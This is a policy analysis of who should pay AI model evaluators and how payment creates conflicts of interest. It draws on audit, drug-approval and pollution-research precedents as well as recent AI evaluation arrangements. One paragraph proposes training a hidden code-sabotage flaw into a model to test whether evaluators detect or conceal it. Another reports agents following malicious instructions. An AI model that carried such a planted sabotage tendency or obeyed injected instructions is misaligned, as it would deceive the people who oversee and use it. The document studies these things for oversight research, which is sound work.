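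An AI evaluator could mislead readers in much the same way without recording any false scores. A funder might choose tasks that the model is unlikely to complete, or pay for too little of the careful prompting needed to get the model's best performance. The return visits that worked in Gujarat would not catch either problem, because a second team running the same weak test would get the same low score. An institute would need an outsider to review its choice of tests, preferably before anyone knew the results.

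### Fees that depend on meeting a deadline

Fees can put pressure on a public agency even if no company chooses its staff. For two decades before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to review nine out of ten priority drugs within six months, and nine out of ten others within 12 (later ten) months. If it missed that target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

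A 2008 study of these deadlines by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn provoked debate among political scientists and FDA officials, including a published response by Nardinelli and colleagues. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period. It first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen to about a twelfth of the sixth-month level.

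They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. The odds of a later black-box warning, which alerts doctors to a serious danger, were 3.27 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If two in every 100 of the other drugs were withdrawn, that second ratio would imply about 12 in every 100 of the drugs approved just before a deadline. The FDA also issued more safety alerts about these drugs. The researchers suspect that reviewers ran short of time for the last stage of the review, when they settle a drug's label and how to manage its risks.

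One objection is that difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more trouble afterwards. The researchers controlled for each drug's target disease and priority status, the number of earlier drugs for that disease, and the company's experience with the FDA. These controls reduce the problem but can't capture everything a reviewer knew about a drug. The study also leaves out drugs the FDA did not approve, because the researchers lacked consistent data on them. It measures later harm without weighing it against the benefit to patients who got useful drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

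The study also can't establish whether deadlines without money attached would have had the same effect, because the FDA received its fees and its deadlines together. It does suggest that a condition on fees can harm the quality of decisions even when the condition concerns only their timing. That matters for AI evaluators because developers want to release models quickly. Suppose the example institute tested 20 models a year and lost its fees if it finished fewer than 90% of its reports before the planned launch. It could finish only two reports late each year without losing its fees, and staff who found something worrying in the final week would have a financial reason not to investigate it. Paying the institute whether or not it finished on time would remove that reason.

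### How far the results apply to AI

These findings apply best to AI evaluations that have an agreed right answer and that others can repeat. The number of paying companies also matters, because an evaluator with many clients can more easily afford to lose one. The table compares the fields on those points and separates two kinds of AI evaluation that differ greatly.

| Field | Agreed true value | Possible repeat check | Companies that could pay |
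|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Yes, within measurement error | A second reading about ten days later | 473 plants in the experiment |
| Bond ratings | Only later, from defaults across many bonds | Another agency's rating of the same bond | Many issuers |
| Drug and device studies | Approximately, after several good trials | A new trial, which is slow and costly | Many manufacturers |
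| Drug approvals | Partly, from later warnings and withdrawals | Monitoring of patients after approval | At least 50 companies |
| AI capability tests | Mostly, for a fixed model and test method | A second run of the same tasks | A few leading developers |
| Judgements of catastrophic AI risk | No | A second opinion on the same evidence | A few leading developers |

Capability tests are the closest match to the Gujarat audits. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, another team can run the same tasks on the same version of the model. The result will vary a little between runs, as pollution readings do. A larger problem is that a more skilful team may get a better result from the model, so two honest evaluators can disagree. They would need to agree beforehand on the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and the developer would have to keep an unchanged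 copy of the model available.

The example institute could afford repeat checks. If it runs 100,000 test attempts a year, repeating a random 20% would add 20,000 attempts, which would cost $1 million at $50 each or $7 million at $350 each, before staff time. The higher figure is 7% of the institute's budget. For the checks to be useful, the second team would have to be as independent of the developer as the colleges in Gujarat were of the plants.

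Judgements about catastrophic risk are much harder to check. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk from automated research, no instrument could show which of them was right. A judgement that the risk was low may be wrong even if no disaster follows, just as a badly rated bond may still be repaid. Rating agencies can compare their grades with thousands of outcomes, but the most an AI institute could do is have another group assess the same evidence and publish the disagreements. There is probably more room for bias in such judgements than in Gujarat, because an evaluator who leans towards the funder is less likely to be caught, though none of the four studies measures how much more.

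The small number of developers probably makes the problem worse. A Gujarat audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, so one client made up about 7% of a full workload. METR's review of frontier risks in early 2026 covered four developers. If four developers split the example institute's costs equally, each would pay 25%. Assigning evaluators by lot would also protect them less with so few developers, because each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again.

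Having few evaluators has one advantage. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives auditors a stronger incentive to be honest in a concentrated market, although recent American history suggests that this isn't enough without oversight. They also think that assignments longer than a year may be preferable where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about each client, as an evaluator surely does with an AI developer. A long assignment would save the evaluator from starting again each year, but it would also give staff more time to form the friendships that critics worry about at METR.

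### Testing the question on AI evaluators directly

A direct experiment would assign some evaluators to be paid by the developer and others from a central fund, then compare their reports. But with 20 models a year, each group would evaluate only ten. If misleading reports were as common as false readings in Gujarat, the expected count would be about three in the first group and one or none in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Counting every task separately would produce larger numbers but would not solve the problem, because a model's results on similar tasks tend to be correlated.

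The bond study suggests a more efficient design, in which two evaluators with different payers assess the same model. Anthropic already has arrangements with Accenture, which it pays, and METR, which it does not. If both assessed the same model on the same questions, without seeing each other's drafts, readers could compare their conclusions. The two organisations also differ in expertise, so a single disagreement would be weak evidence that the payer matters. A consistent pattern across several models and developers would be more informative.

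Risk judgements usually can't be checked against a known correct answer, but researchers could create one by training a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to sabotage code under certain conditions. They could then ask evaluators on different payment terms to assess the model without telling them what the flaw is. The researchers would need to see the evaluators' working notes as well as their final reports, to tell whether an evaluator who didn't report the flaw had missed it or left it out. Missing it would be a problem of competence, but finding it and leaving it out would be direct evidence that something, possibly the payer, affected the report.

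## Evaluation paid for by one developer or one government

The simplest way to finance an evaluator is for one developer or one government to pay the whole bill. Nobody has to negotiate shares, and work can start as soon as two parties sign. But the evaluator then has no other income. If one developer paid the example institute's full $100 million a year and was free not to renew, an adverse finding would cost the institute an expected $150 million, compared with $60 million if the developer paid 40%. Both figures assume that the finding raises the chance of non-renewal by 50 percentage points and that three years of funding are at stake. Shared financing is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than the single-payer arrangements already in use.

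### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, the company named Accenture as the first of them. Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether the models behave as their developer intends). Accenture had agreed to buy Faculty in a deal valued at about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*.

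Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations. Each company expects to invest $1 billion or more in evaluation capacity over five years, but that is not a contract price, so Accenture's fee cannot be inferred from it. Anthropic justified direct payment by citing the urgency of the work, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reported. Until such sources exist, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR, for instance, would use its own money.

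Accenture already had a large business relationship with the company it will evaluate. In December 2025 the two firms formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also agreed to give tens of thousands of its programmers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. TechInformed reports that Anthropic described this as its largest deployment of the tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture still had the largest deployment when it became an evaluator.

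Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer, its partner in selling to other companies and its paid evaluator. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture's consultants might have to explain it to clients they had advised to use the model. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies.

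A secure evaluation contract may do little to protect an evaluator from pressure if the evaluator has other business that depends on the developer. Suppose a consulting firm evaluates a developer for $100 million a year, under a long contract that limits the added chance of non-renewal after an adverse finding to 2 percentage points. Over three years, the firm's expected loss from such a finding is $6 million. Suppose the firm also earns $400 million a year by helping clients use the developer's models, and an adverse finding raises its chance of losing that work by 10 percentage points. The expected loss of consulting revenue over the same period is $120 million, or 20 times as much.

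Some facts reduce the concern about Accenture. It announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The evaluation agreement is non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to assess other developers too. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be roughly 0.3% of the total. For Faculty's managers, however, the same sum would equal a fifth of the price of their business. Partnerships with both developers also give Accenture an interest in corporate customers trusting advanced AI in general.

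### Reasons to let the developer pay

Speed is the best argument for direct payment. Anthropic named an evaluator less than a week after its promise, when no pooled fund existed to pay for the work. A developer that waited for such a fund would meanwhile train and release models without embedded evaluators, unless donors paid for the evaluators.

Developers can also fund a much larger effort than most evaluators could alone. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told the broadcaster that the network of evaluators is "not robust enough right now". Training evaluators would remain useful if somebody else later took over the funding. However, a large budget does not guarantee good evaluators, and much of what Faculty's staff learn may concern Anthropic's own systems.

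Access is a weaker argument for having developers pay for evaluation, because METR has obtained non-public information from developers without charging a fee. Still, a paid contractor owes its client confidentiality, which may make a developer more willing to open its systems.

### Reasons against

A developer that pays its evaluator usually also chooses it. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* compares this to a drug company that funds a trial, picks the investigators and decides what they may publish. Gujarat's old audit system, in which plants chose and paid outside auditors, is a closer parallel, although a large firm such as Accenture has far more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm does.

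Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an evaluator's worry about giving an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Control over access adds to the pressure. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of its assessors' teams.

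The developer also pays the employees an embedded evaluator wants to question. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation. Whoever is right, employees who hear about the dismissals may tell evaluators less, and changing who pays the evaluators would not fix that.

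Some measures to protect trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on one client. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring staff from working at another developer while embedded at one. A firm as large as Accenture could form separate teams, but a group of 30 people might have to commit most of its staff to a single developer. That developer would then provide more of the group's income and have more power over its future.

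Finally, an interim arrangement may last longer than intended. Anthropic has linked the end of direct payment to the arrival of pooled or public funding, which no developer is obliged to create. A fixed end date in the contract would make the commitment firmer. The replacement would also have to select the assessors, not just pay them. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would give both functions to a fund, and the evidence from Gujarat supports keeping them together.

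### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

When a developer pays for a test instead of a report, the conflict of interest comes more from the developer's ownership of the test than from the evaluator's interest in having its contract renewed. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for measuring AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged the funding in a revised version of its paper on 20 December. On the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

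Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around the time of o3's launch. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved, and he accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed not to train models on them, but Besiroglu described the agreement as verbal. To check scores independently, Epoch then prepared 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

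When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, below the score OpenAI had reported. The gap does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing, and Epoch had since changed the problem set. But readers could not easily tell whether these differences or misconduct explained the gap, because OpenAI had paid for the test and held the answers.

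Announcing the funding at the start would have solved only part of the problem. Mathematicians deciding whether to contribute, and readers deciding whether to trust a score, also needed to know who owned the questions and who could see the solutions. An evaluator can refuse a contract that would keep any of these facts secret. It can also withhold part of every test from the funder, which takes little work compared with writing the test.

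### Evaluators financed by investors

Vals AI is a for-profit company that measures how well models perform tasks from particular industries. According to CNBC, it raised $40 million from investors in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. If each employee cost $464,000 a year, the figure implied by AVERI's budget, the $40 million would cover a staff of 30 for nearly three years without any sales.

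One advantage of investors' money over an annual contract is that shareholders cannot normally withdraw it because they dislike a report. An evaluator with three years of cash can therefore risk offending a client, but this becomes harder as the cash runs down. The company must then earn enough from customers or persuade investors to put in more, and investors will look closely at its sales.

An evaluator's incentives therefore depend on who its customers are. A bank choosing between models wants to know which one makes fewer mistakes and gains nothing from a flattering score, while a developer paying for the same test may want a figure it can advertise. An evaluator that sells mainly to buyers of AI thus has a stronger incentive to score models accurately than one that sells mainly to developers. But buyers are probably more willing to pay for tests of accuracy in law or finance than for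 tests of whether a model could help to make a weapon.

The investors may also own shares in developers, and a developer may invest directly, as Anthropic did in Goodfire. A venture fund with $10 million in an evaluator and $500 million in a developer would lose more if the developer's value fell by 3% ($15 million) than if the evaluator failed completely ($10 million). The fund could act on that interest only if it had some influence over the evaluator, which is a reason to publish investors' voting rights and board seats along with their names.

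### What new laws and the White House Accord settle

American politicians have done more to encourage outside evaluation than to settle who pays for it. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement of September 2026, President Trump encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The wording leaves the choice of partner to the company and does not require outside funding, so a developer could apparently comply by hiring a firm such as Accenture. OpenAI chose its own four assessors and then cited their work to support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro.

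California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. SB 813 creates a framework for these organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bills. A registry helps developers find qualified auditors and can let the state exclude bad ones, but it does not by itself stop a developer from picking the most lenient auditor on the list.

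The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, also relies on independent verification organisations. Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped draft the bill, proposed in 2025 that government license such organisations and let them compete in a market. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

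An evaluator that needs a licence could lose the right to work for any client if it files a false report, though the client's money is still at stake. As with reputation, this threat works only if false reports are likely enough to be discovered. To catch them, the government would need competent evaluators of its own to repeat some of the licensed evaluators' tests.

### The British and American institutes

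Britain and the United States each fund a government body that evaluates AI, but Britain spends far more. According to Mint, the AI Security Institute received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has $10 million a year. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Mint's figure for CAISI matches the $10 million ceiling that Congress set for the centre's predecessor in the 2024 budget.

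At $1.35 to the pound, £66 million is about $89 million, close to the cost of the example institute and nearly nine times CAISI's budget. CAISI's $10 million would support about 21 people at AVERI's cost per person, not counting any large computing bill. Comparing budgets may overstate the difference in capacity, because CAISI can draw on expertise elsewhere in NIST and in other federal agencies.

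The British government added £120 million for its institute in October 2026, as part of a package described in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). The money would cover about 22 months of spending at the earlier rate. If the institute instead used it to grow, for instance by spending an extra £40 million a year for three years, its annual budget would rise by about 60%, to £106 million.

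Neither institute was created by legislation. The British one is part of a government department, so it has no separate legal existence and ministers can reorganise it without an act of Parliament. The American centre started under executive action in 2023, inside an agency that sets technical standards and does not regulate companies. Both have worked through voluntary agreements. The American centre's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release.

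Political influence can matter more than these formal powers. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the White House lifted its block on new American models in October 2026. During the block, the British government's money could not buy its institute access to those models, which was what the institute most needed. An institute funded by one government may therefore depend on another that contributes nothing to its budget.

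### The state's own conflicts of interest

Governments want domestic AI companies to succeed. The British package of October 2026 gave £120 million each to the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Fund, which backs British AI companies. It also expanded a programme for buying from British start-ups. If the institute found a dangerous flaw in a model from one of these companies, the government could be embarrassed as the company's investor and customer and as the institute's funder. Careers also link government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who praised the new biosecurity lab on Anthropic's behalf, had previously advised the prime minister on AI.

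Governments also buy AI from the companies they evaluate. In February 2025, on the day it renamed its institute, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. That July, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ministry that relies on a model has reason to want evaluators to report flaws to it privately rather than publish them.

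Military and intelligence agencies have another reason to keep findings secret. If evaluators discover that a model can break into a common type of computer system, the system's owners need a warning so they can fix it, but an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit the weakness first. Secrecy is sometimes justified because a detailed report could help attackers, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a government is withholding a finding to protect the public or to keep an advantage.

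In 2025 both countries changed their institutes' names and tasks, which is the clearest evidence of a government's power over its institute. The British body began as the AI Safety Institute, and its concerns ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

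The American body changed further. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with outside research partners and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. He told it to test models for national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and guard against what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This last task made CAISI responsible for defending the commercial interests abroad of the American companies it evaluates.

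These changes show that a government can decide which findings its institute will look for, though not that either government altered a finding. Under the definition used earlier, a minister who would redirect an institute whatever it reported makes its funding insecure but does not punish an adverse finding. Even so, staff who can guess which subjects the next minister will dislike may avoid them in advance.

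CAISI's first major evaluation under its new name shows how accurate work can serve a national purpose. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones, and found that software agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. Lutnick used the results to argue that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Other researchers can check CAISI's figures by repeating much of the testing. But choosing a foreign rival as the subject suited the government that paid for the work, and readers would learn more from an equally prominent report on the weaknesses of American models.

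### Whether elections make the state a better payer

Defenders of public funding can reply that governments answer for their decisions in ways companies and donors do not. Voters can remove a government, legislators can question ministers about an institute's work, and public auditors can examine its spending. Anthropic's customers have no comparable say in whom it hires as an evaluator. On this view, a government may properly redirect an institute after an election. The British and American governments had both won elections in 2024, and the institutes' staff did not obviously have a better claim to decide whether public money should go to research on bias or on cyber attacks.

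This is a strong argument for letting governments choose an institute's broad mission, but a much weaker one for letting them control individual findings, because voters cannot hold a minister to account for a report they never see. Elections also give voters little control over how a government treats the institute, since few people will base their vote on a body that costs each British resident about £1 a year. Foreign users of its findings have no vote, although they may face the same risks from the same models.

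A state can fund critical work without giving ministers control of it. Britain's National Audit Office examines government spending and is funded entirely by public money. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons who serves a single ten-year term, and a commission of members of Parliament, rather than the finance ministry, reviews its budget. A minister whose department is criticized in a report therefore cannot easily cut the office's funding the next year. An AI institute with similar protection would still have only one payer, but an adverse finding would put much less of its income at risk. Such protection would require an act of Parliament, and the AI Security Institute has so far had only a minister's support.

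## Budgets shared between government and industry

In a shared budget, government and private funders contribute in agreed proportions, and a single management spends the money on a common programme. If either side leaves, the evaluator still has some income, unless the remaining side's payments depend on the other's. The best-documented example is the Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that has worked on air pollution since 1980 with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of cars, trucks and engines.

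### What counts as a shared budget

Other arrangements also combine public and private money. A government can subsidize work that a company controls, such as a developer's own safety research. Under a joint research contract, a government laboratory and a company work together on one project, and the partnership ends when the project does. American federal laboratories often use a contract that lets the company contribute money, staff or equipment but does not let the laboratory pay the company.

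Two funders can also pay the same body for different projects. If a government gave the example institute $60 million to test for weapons risks and developers gave it $40 million to test reliability, the institute would have a mixed income but two separate budgets. The developers could end the reliability tests by withdrawing their money, because the government's money would be set aside for the weapons tests. In a shared budget, by contrast, nobody can trace one funder's money to a particular report.

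### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written by the president of the Health Effects Institute at the time, says that the EPA and the companies were on poor terms and that their "dueling, defensive science" did little to advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives spent 1978 and 1979 looking for a better way to produce research that both could trust, and the institute opened in 1980. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

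The EPA traditionally provides half of the core budget, and vehicle and engine makers provide the other half (28 companies when the agency described the split in EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*). Greenbaum (2012) told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that both sides must agree on the members of the board, who cannot be current employees of a sponsor. Either side can therefore block a candidate.

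The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee holds open competitions, chooses the studies and oversees them. The Review Committee takes no part in a study until the researchers submit their final report. It then examines the report with the help of at least two biostatisticians and can demand the underlying data. The institute publishes the committee's commentary alongside the report, whether or not the study found harm.

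Sponsors help set priorities in a strategic plan that the institute renews every five years, on the same cycle as its funding, but they have no say in which studies it selects. The institute also takes no policy positions, because its board fears that readers would see later findings as a defence of earlier advice. An AI institute with the same rule could report that a model helps people make weapons but could not recommend against releasing it.

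### The reanalysis of the Six Cities study

In 1997 the EPA set new limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across, based partly on two studies. Researchers at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six cities for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In a larger study, which used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, the difference between the most and least polluted cities was 17%.

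Industry and members of Congress wanted the raw data. According to Truckinginfo, the researchers had promised participants confidentiality and refused to give the records to industry lawyers, so the EPA negotiated a compromise that sent the records to the Health Effects Institute instead. Harvard and the Cancer Society formally asked the institute to organise the work.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the board chose nine experts to oversee the project. The board excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies but did not automatically reject people who had spoken publicly about the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about this kind of evidence. A separate advisory board included people from the oil company Mobil, the EPA and the autoworkers'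 union.

Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The experts treated it as a possible conflict of interest if applicants had collaborated closely with the original researchers, done research to support one side, or written the EPA's scientific case. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which presented its plan for public comment in April 1998.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It got increases of 28% for the six cities and 18% for the larger study, very close to the published figures. The team then tried other methods, and found that adjusting for exercise, lung function and marital status made little difference. The link between particles and deaths weakened after adjusting for similarities between neighbouring cities or for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the six cities, it also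 weakened substantially when the team accounted for the general decline in particle levels over time, but it remained positive and statistically significant.

A separate review panel checked the work and added cautions, including that no single study of this type can establish cause and effect. The original researchers could publish comments in the same volume but had no part in running the analysis.

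### How far the opposing sides accepted the work

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, found that both EPA and industry officials considered the institute's work credible, objective and of high quality. This early review is the clearest evidence that both funders trusted the institute. The institute had completed only 4 of its 49 projects by then, so the officials were judging the institute itself more than its results.

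Greenbaum reports that the EPA, industry and Congress all called for the Six Cities reanalysis. This shows they were willing to let the institute examine the question, though they may not all have accepted its findings. Between 2011 and 2013, a House committee was still pressing the EPA for the Cancer Society data.

Equal funding probably helped persuade both sides to hand the dispute to the institute. The result was then harder to dismiss because known critics helped oversee the work, outsiders could comment on the plan, and the final report included the analyses that weakened the original finding. Nobody has tested these features separately, and much of the evidence on them comes from the institute. An AI institute could adopt most of them regardless of who funded it.

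Some critics objected to the data. An article published by Fox News said that the Cancer Society had collected its information through 70,000 volunteers, who questioned friends, relatives and neighbours. The article also took one result of the reanalysis as a sign that the answers were unreliable: people who exercised heavily were no less likely to die than people who did not exercise. A reanalysis can correct faulty calculations, but it cannot make people's answers from 1982 more accurate. Similarly, a second team that checks the scores on an AI test cannot correct for the test being badly designed.

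The institute's independence also has drawbacks for its funders. In 1986 the EPA rated at least 44% of the institute's research as highly relevant to current policy, and Congress's auditors suggested that the agency and the institute talk more openly to increase the number of projects both considered relevant. The reanalysis took more than three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to publication in July 2000. AI developers may replace a model several times in that period, so an AI institute would have to recruit its reviewers and agree the terms of access before a dispute began.

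Government and industry no longer contribute equally to the Health Effects Institute's budget. According to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), the agency granted $25 million for 2015 to 2020. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists the agency's grant for September 2025 to August 2030 as $15 million, which is 40% less before adjusting for inflation.

The Health Effects Institute's accounts show how a funder can reduce the shared part of a budget while paying more overall. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million. Industry contributions, which may include some from companies that don't make vehicles, stayed at about $5.3 million. But the EPA's contracts for energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so its total payments increased by about $0.7 million. The accounts don't include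 a reason for the changes, but the end of one five-year grant may explain part of the fall in grants.

### Whether opposed funders cancel each other's bias

Shared budgets appeal partly because government and industry, as funders with opposite interests, are thought to cancel each other's influence. An evaluator that leans towards either side angers the other, so its safest course is to report what it finds. This argument depends on four premises.

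1. The funders want different findings. In the 1970s the EPA had rules to defend and the vehicle makers had costs to avoid.
2. Each funder can recognise a report that favours the other. This takes expertise and access to the data, which a small government office may lack.
3. Each can punish such a report about equally. Equal contributions are not enough if only one funder is free to leave.
4. The evaluator cannot avoid trouble by saying little. A vague report may offend neither funder, and neither may complain about a study that the evaluator never started.

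The Health Effects Institute's rules support the second premise by giving reviewers the data, and the fourth by requiring researchers to report all their results. The rules do less about studies that nobody commissions, because both sponsors help set research priorities.

The second premise is also financially demanding. Suppose a government and a group of developers each pay $50 million a year toward the example institute's budget. If an adverse finding made the developers 50 percentage points more likely to leave, with three years of funding at stake, reporting it would cost the institute an expected $75 million. Hiding it could cost just as much if the government found out and reacted the same way. But if the government had only a 40% chance of finding out, hiding it would cost an expected $30 million, so the institute would still have a financial reason to stay silent.

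A long contract with the developers would help more than adding a funder with opposing interests. If reporting a finding raised the chance of the developers leaving by 2 percentage points, even a 5% chance that the government would discover a hidden finding would make honesty cheaper than concealment.

The first premise can also stop being true. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions of those gases. Roll Call's *EPA’s end to endangerment finding eases rules for carmakers* (2026) reports that the agency circulated supportive statements from the car industry. Stellantis, the parent company of Chrysler and a sponsor of the Health Effects Institute, also welcomed the decision.

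The two sides did not agree completely. Domonoske (2026) explained in *EPA will stop regulating greenhouse gases* that carmakers wanted easier rules but not full repeal, because repeal would bring a long legal battle. The repeal is also an indirect test, since the institute mainly studies pollutants that harm people who breathe them. Still, evidence that vehicle emissions do serious harm would now be less welcome to both of the institute's main funders.

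If both funders of the example institute disliked the same finding, the institute's expected loss would double to $150 million, the same as if one developer paid for everything. The shared budget would then offer no protection, and it might do harm by leading readers to believe that the funders were checking each other. Critics of some chemical industry partnerships similarly complain that a few government scientists lend credibility to discussions that industry dominates.

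The Health Effects Institute shows no clear sign of having softened its findings. In February 2025 it published a study by researchers at Oregon State University, which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harmful birth outcomes. In its annual report for 2025, the institute described the result as adding to the evidence for such rules. However, it probably commissioned that study years earlier, so the studies it chooses under the new EPA grant will be a better test. HigherGov lists clean air, American energy dominance and the protection of car industry jobs among that grant's goals.

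Governments and AI developers may have more interests in common than the EPA and the carmakers did in 1980, because governments buy advanced models and want their own AI companies to succeed. A budget shared between one government and its domestic developers would therefore do little to protect an institute from pressure to reassure the public. Adding a foreign government or a group of large customers would bring in funders with more reason to want problems reported.

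### The Alignment Project

In Britain, AI developers already contribute to a fund run by a government evaluator. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to support research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, described a £15 million fund. Its backers included the British and Canadian institutes, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences.

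By February 2026 the fund's total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute says on the fund's website that the first round supported more than 60 projects with grants of up to £1 million. The grants averaged about £450,000.

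OpenAI's contribution is roughly 21% of the fund. A full breakdown by funder does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether government or industry provides more, or whether the funders agreed on fixed proportions. The mix of cash and contributions in kind is also unclear. At the launch, DIGIT reported that support would include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If the £27 million includes all of those credits, they are about 19% of it. Private investors could also offer venture capital to research teams, which would normally give the investors shares in any resulting company.

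The AI Security Institute oversees project selection. OpenAI has said that its money will not influence the choice and will only increase the number of approved teams that receive support, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Developers gain research they may be able to use in their own models, as well as good publicity. The government's February announcement, for example, named OpenAI and Microsoft in its headline.

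The fund's conflict of interest is milder than an evaluator's because the fund supports research and does not judge a funder's product. If a team finds that a promising method fails, no developer has to delay a release. Researchers who want another grant might still avoid showing that a funder's safety method doesn't work.

The greater concern is that the institute also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contribution equals about 8% of the institute's £66 million annual budget, and if OpenAI withdrew, the institute would have a smaller grant programme. The institute could reduce the pressure on its evaluators by keeping them separate from the staff who seek contributions from developers.

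### Legal limits on private money for public agencies

American agencies face stricter limits on taking money from companies. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. The agency can then spend it only if Congress appropriates it or another law allows the agency to keep it. Without such a law, if a developer sent $20 million to CAISI, the American AI centre, the money would go into the government's general funds.

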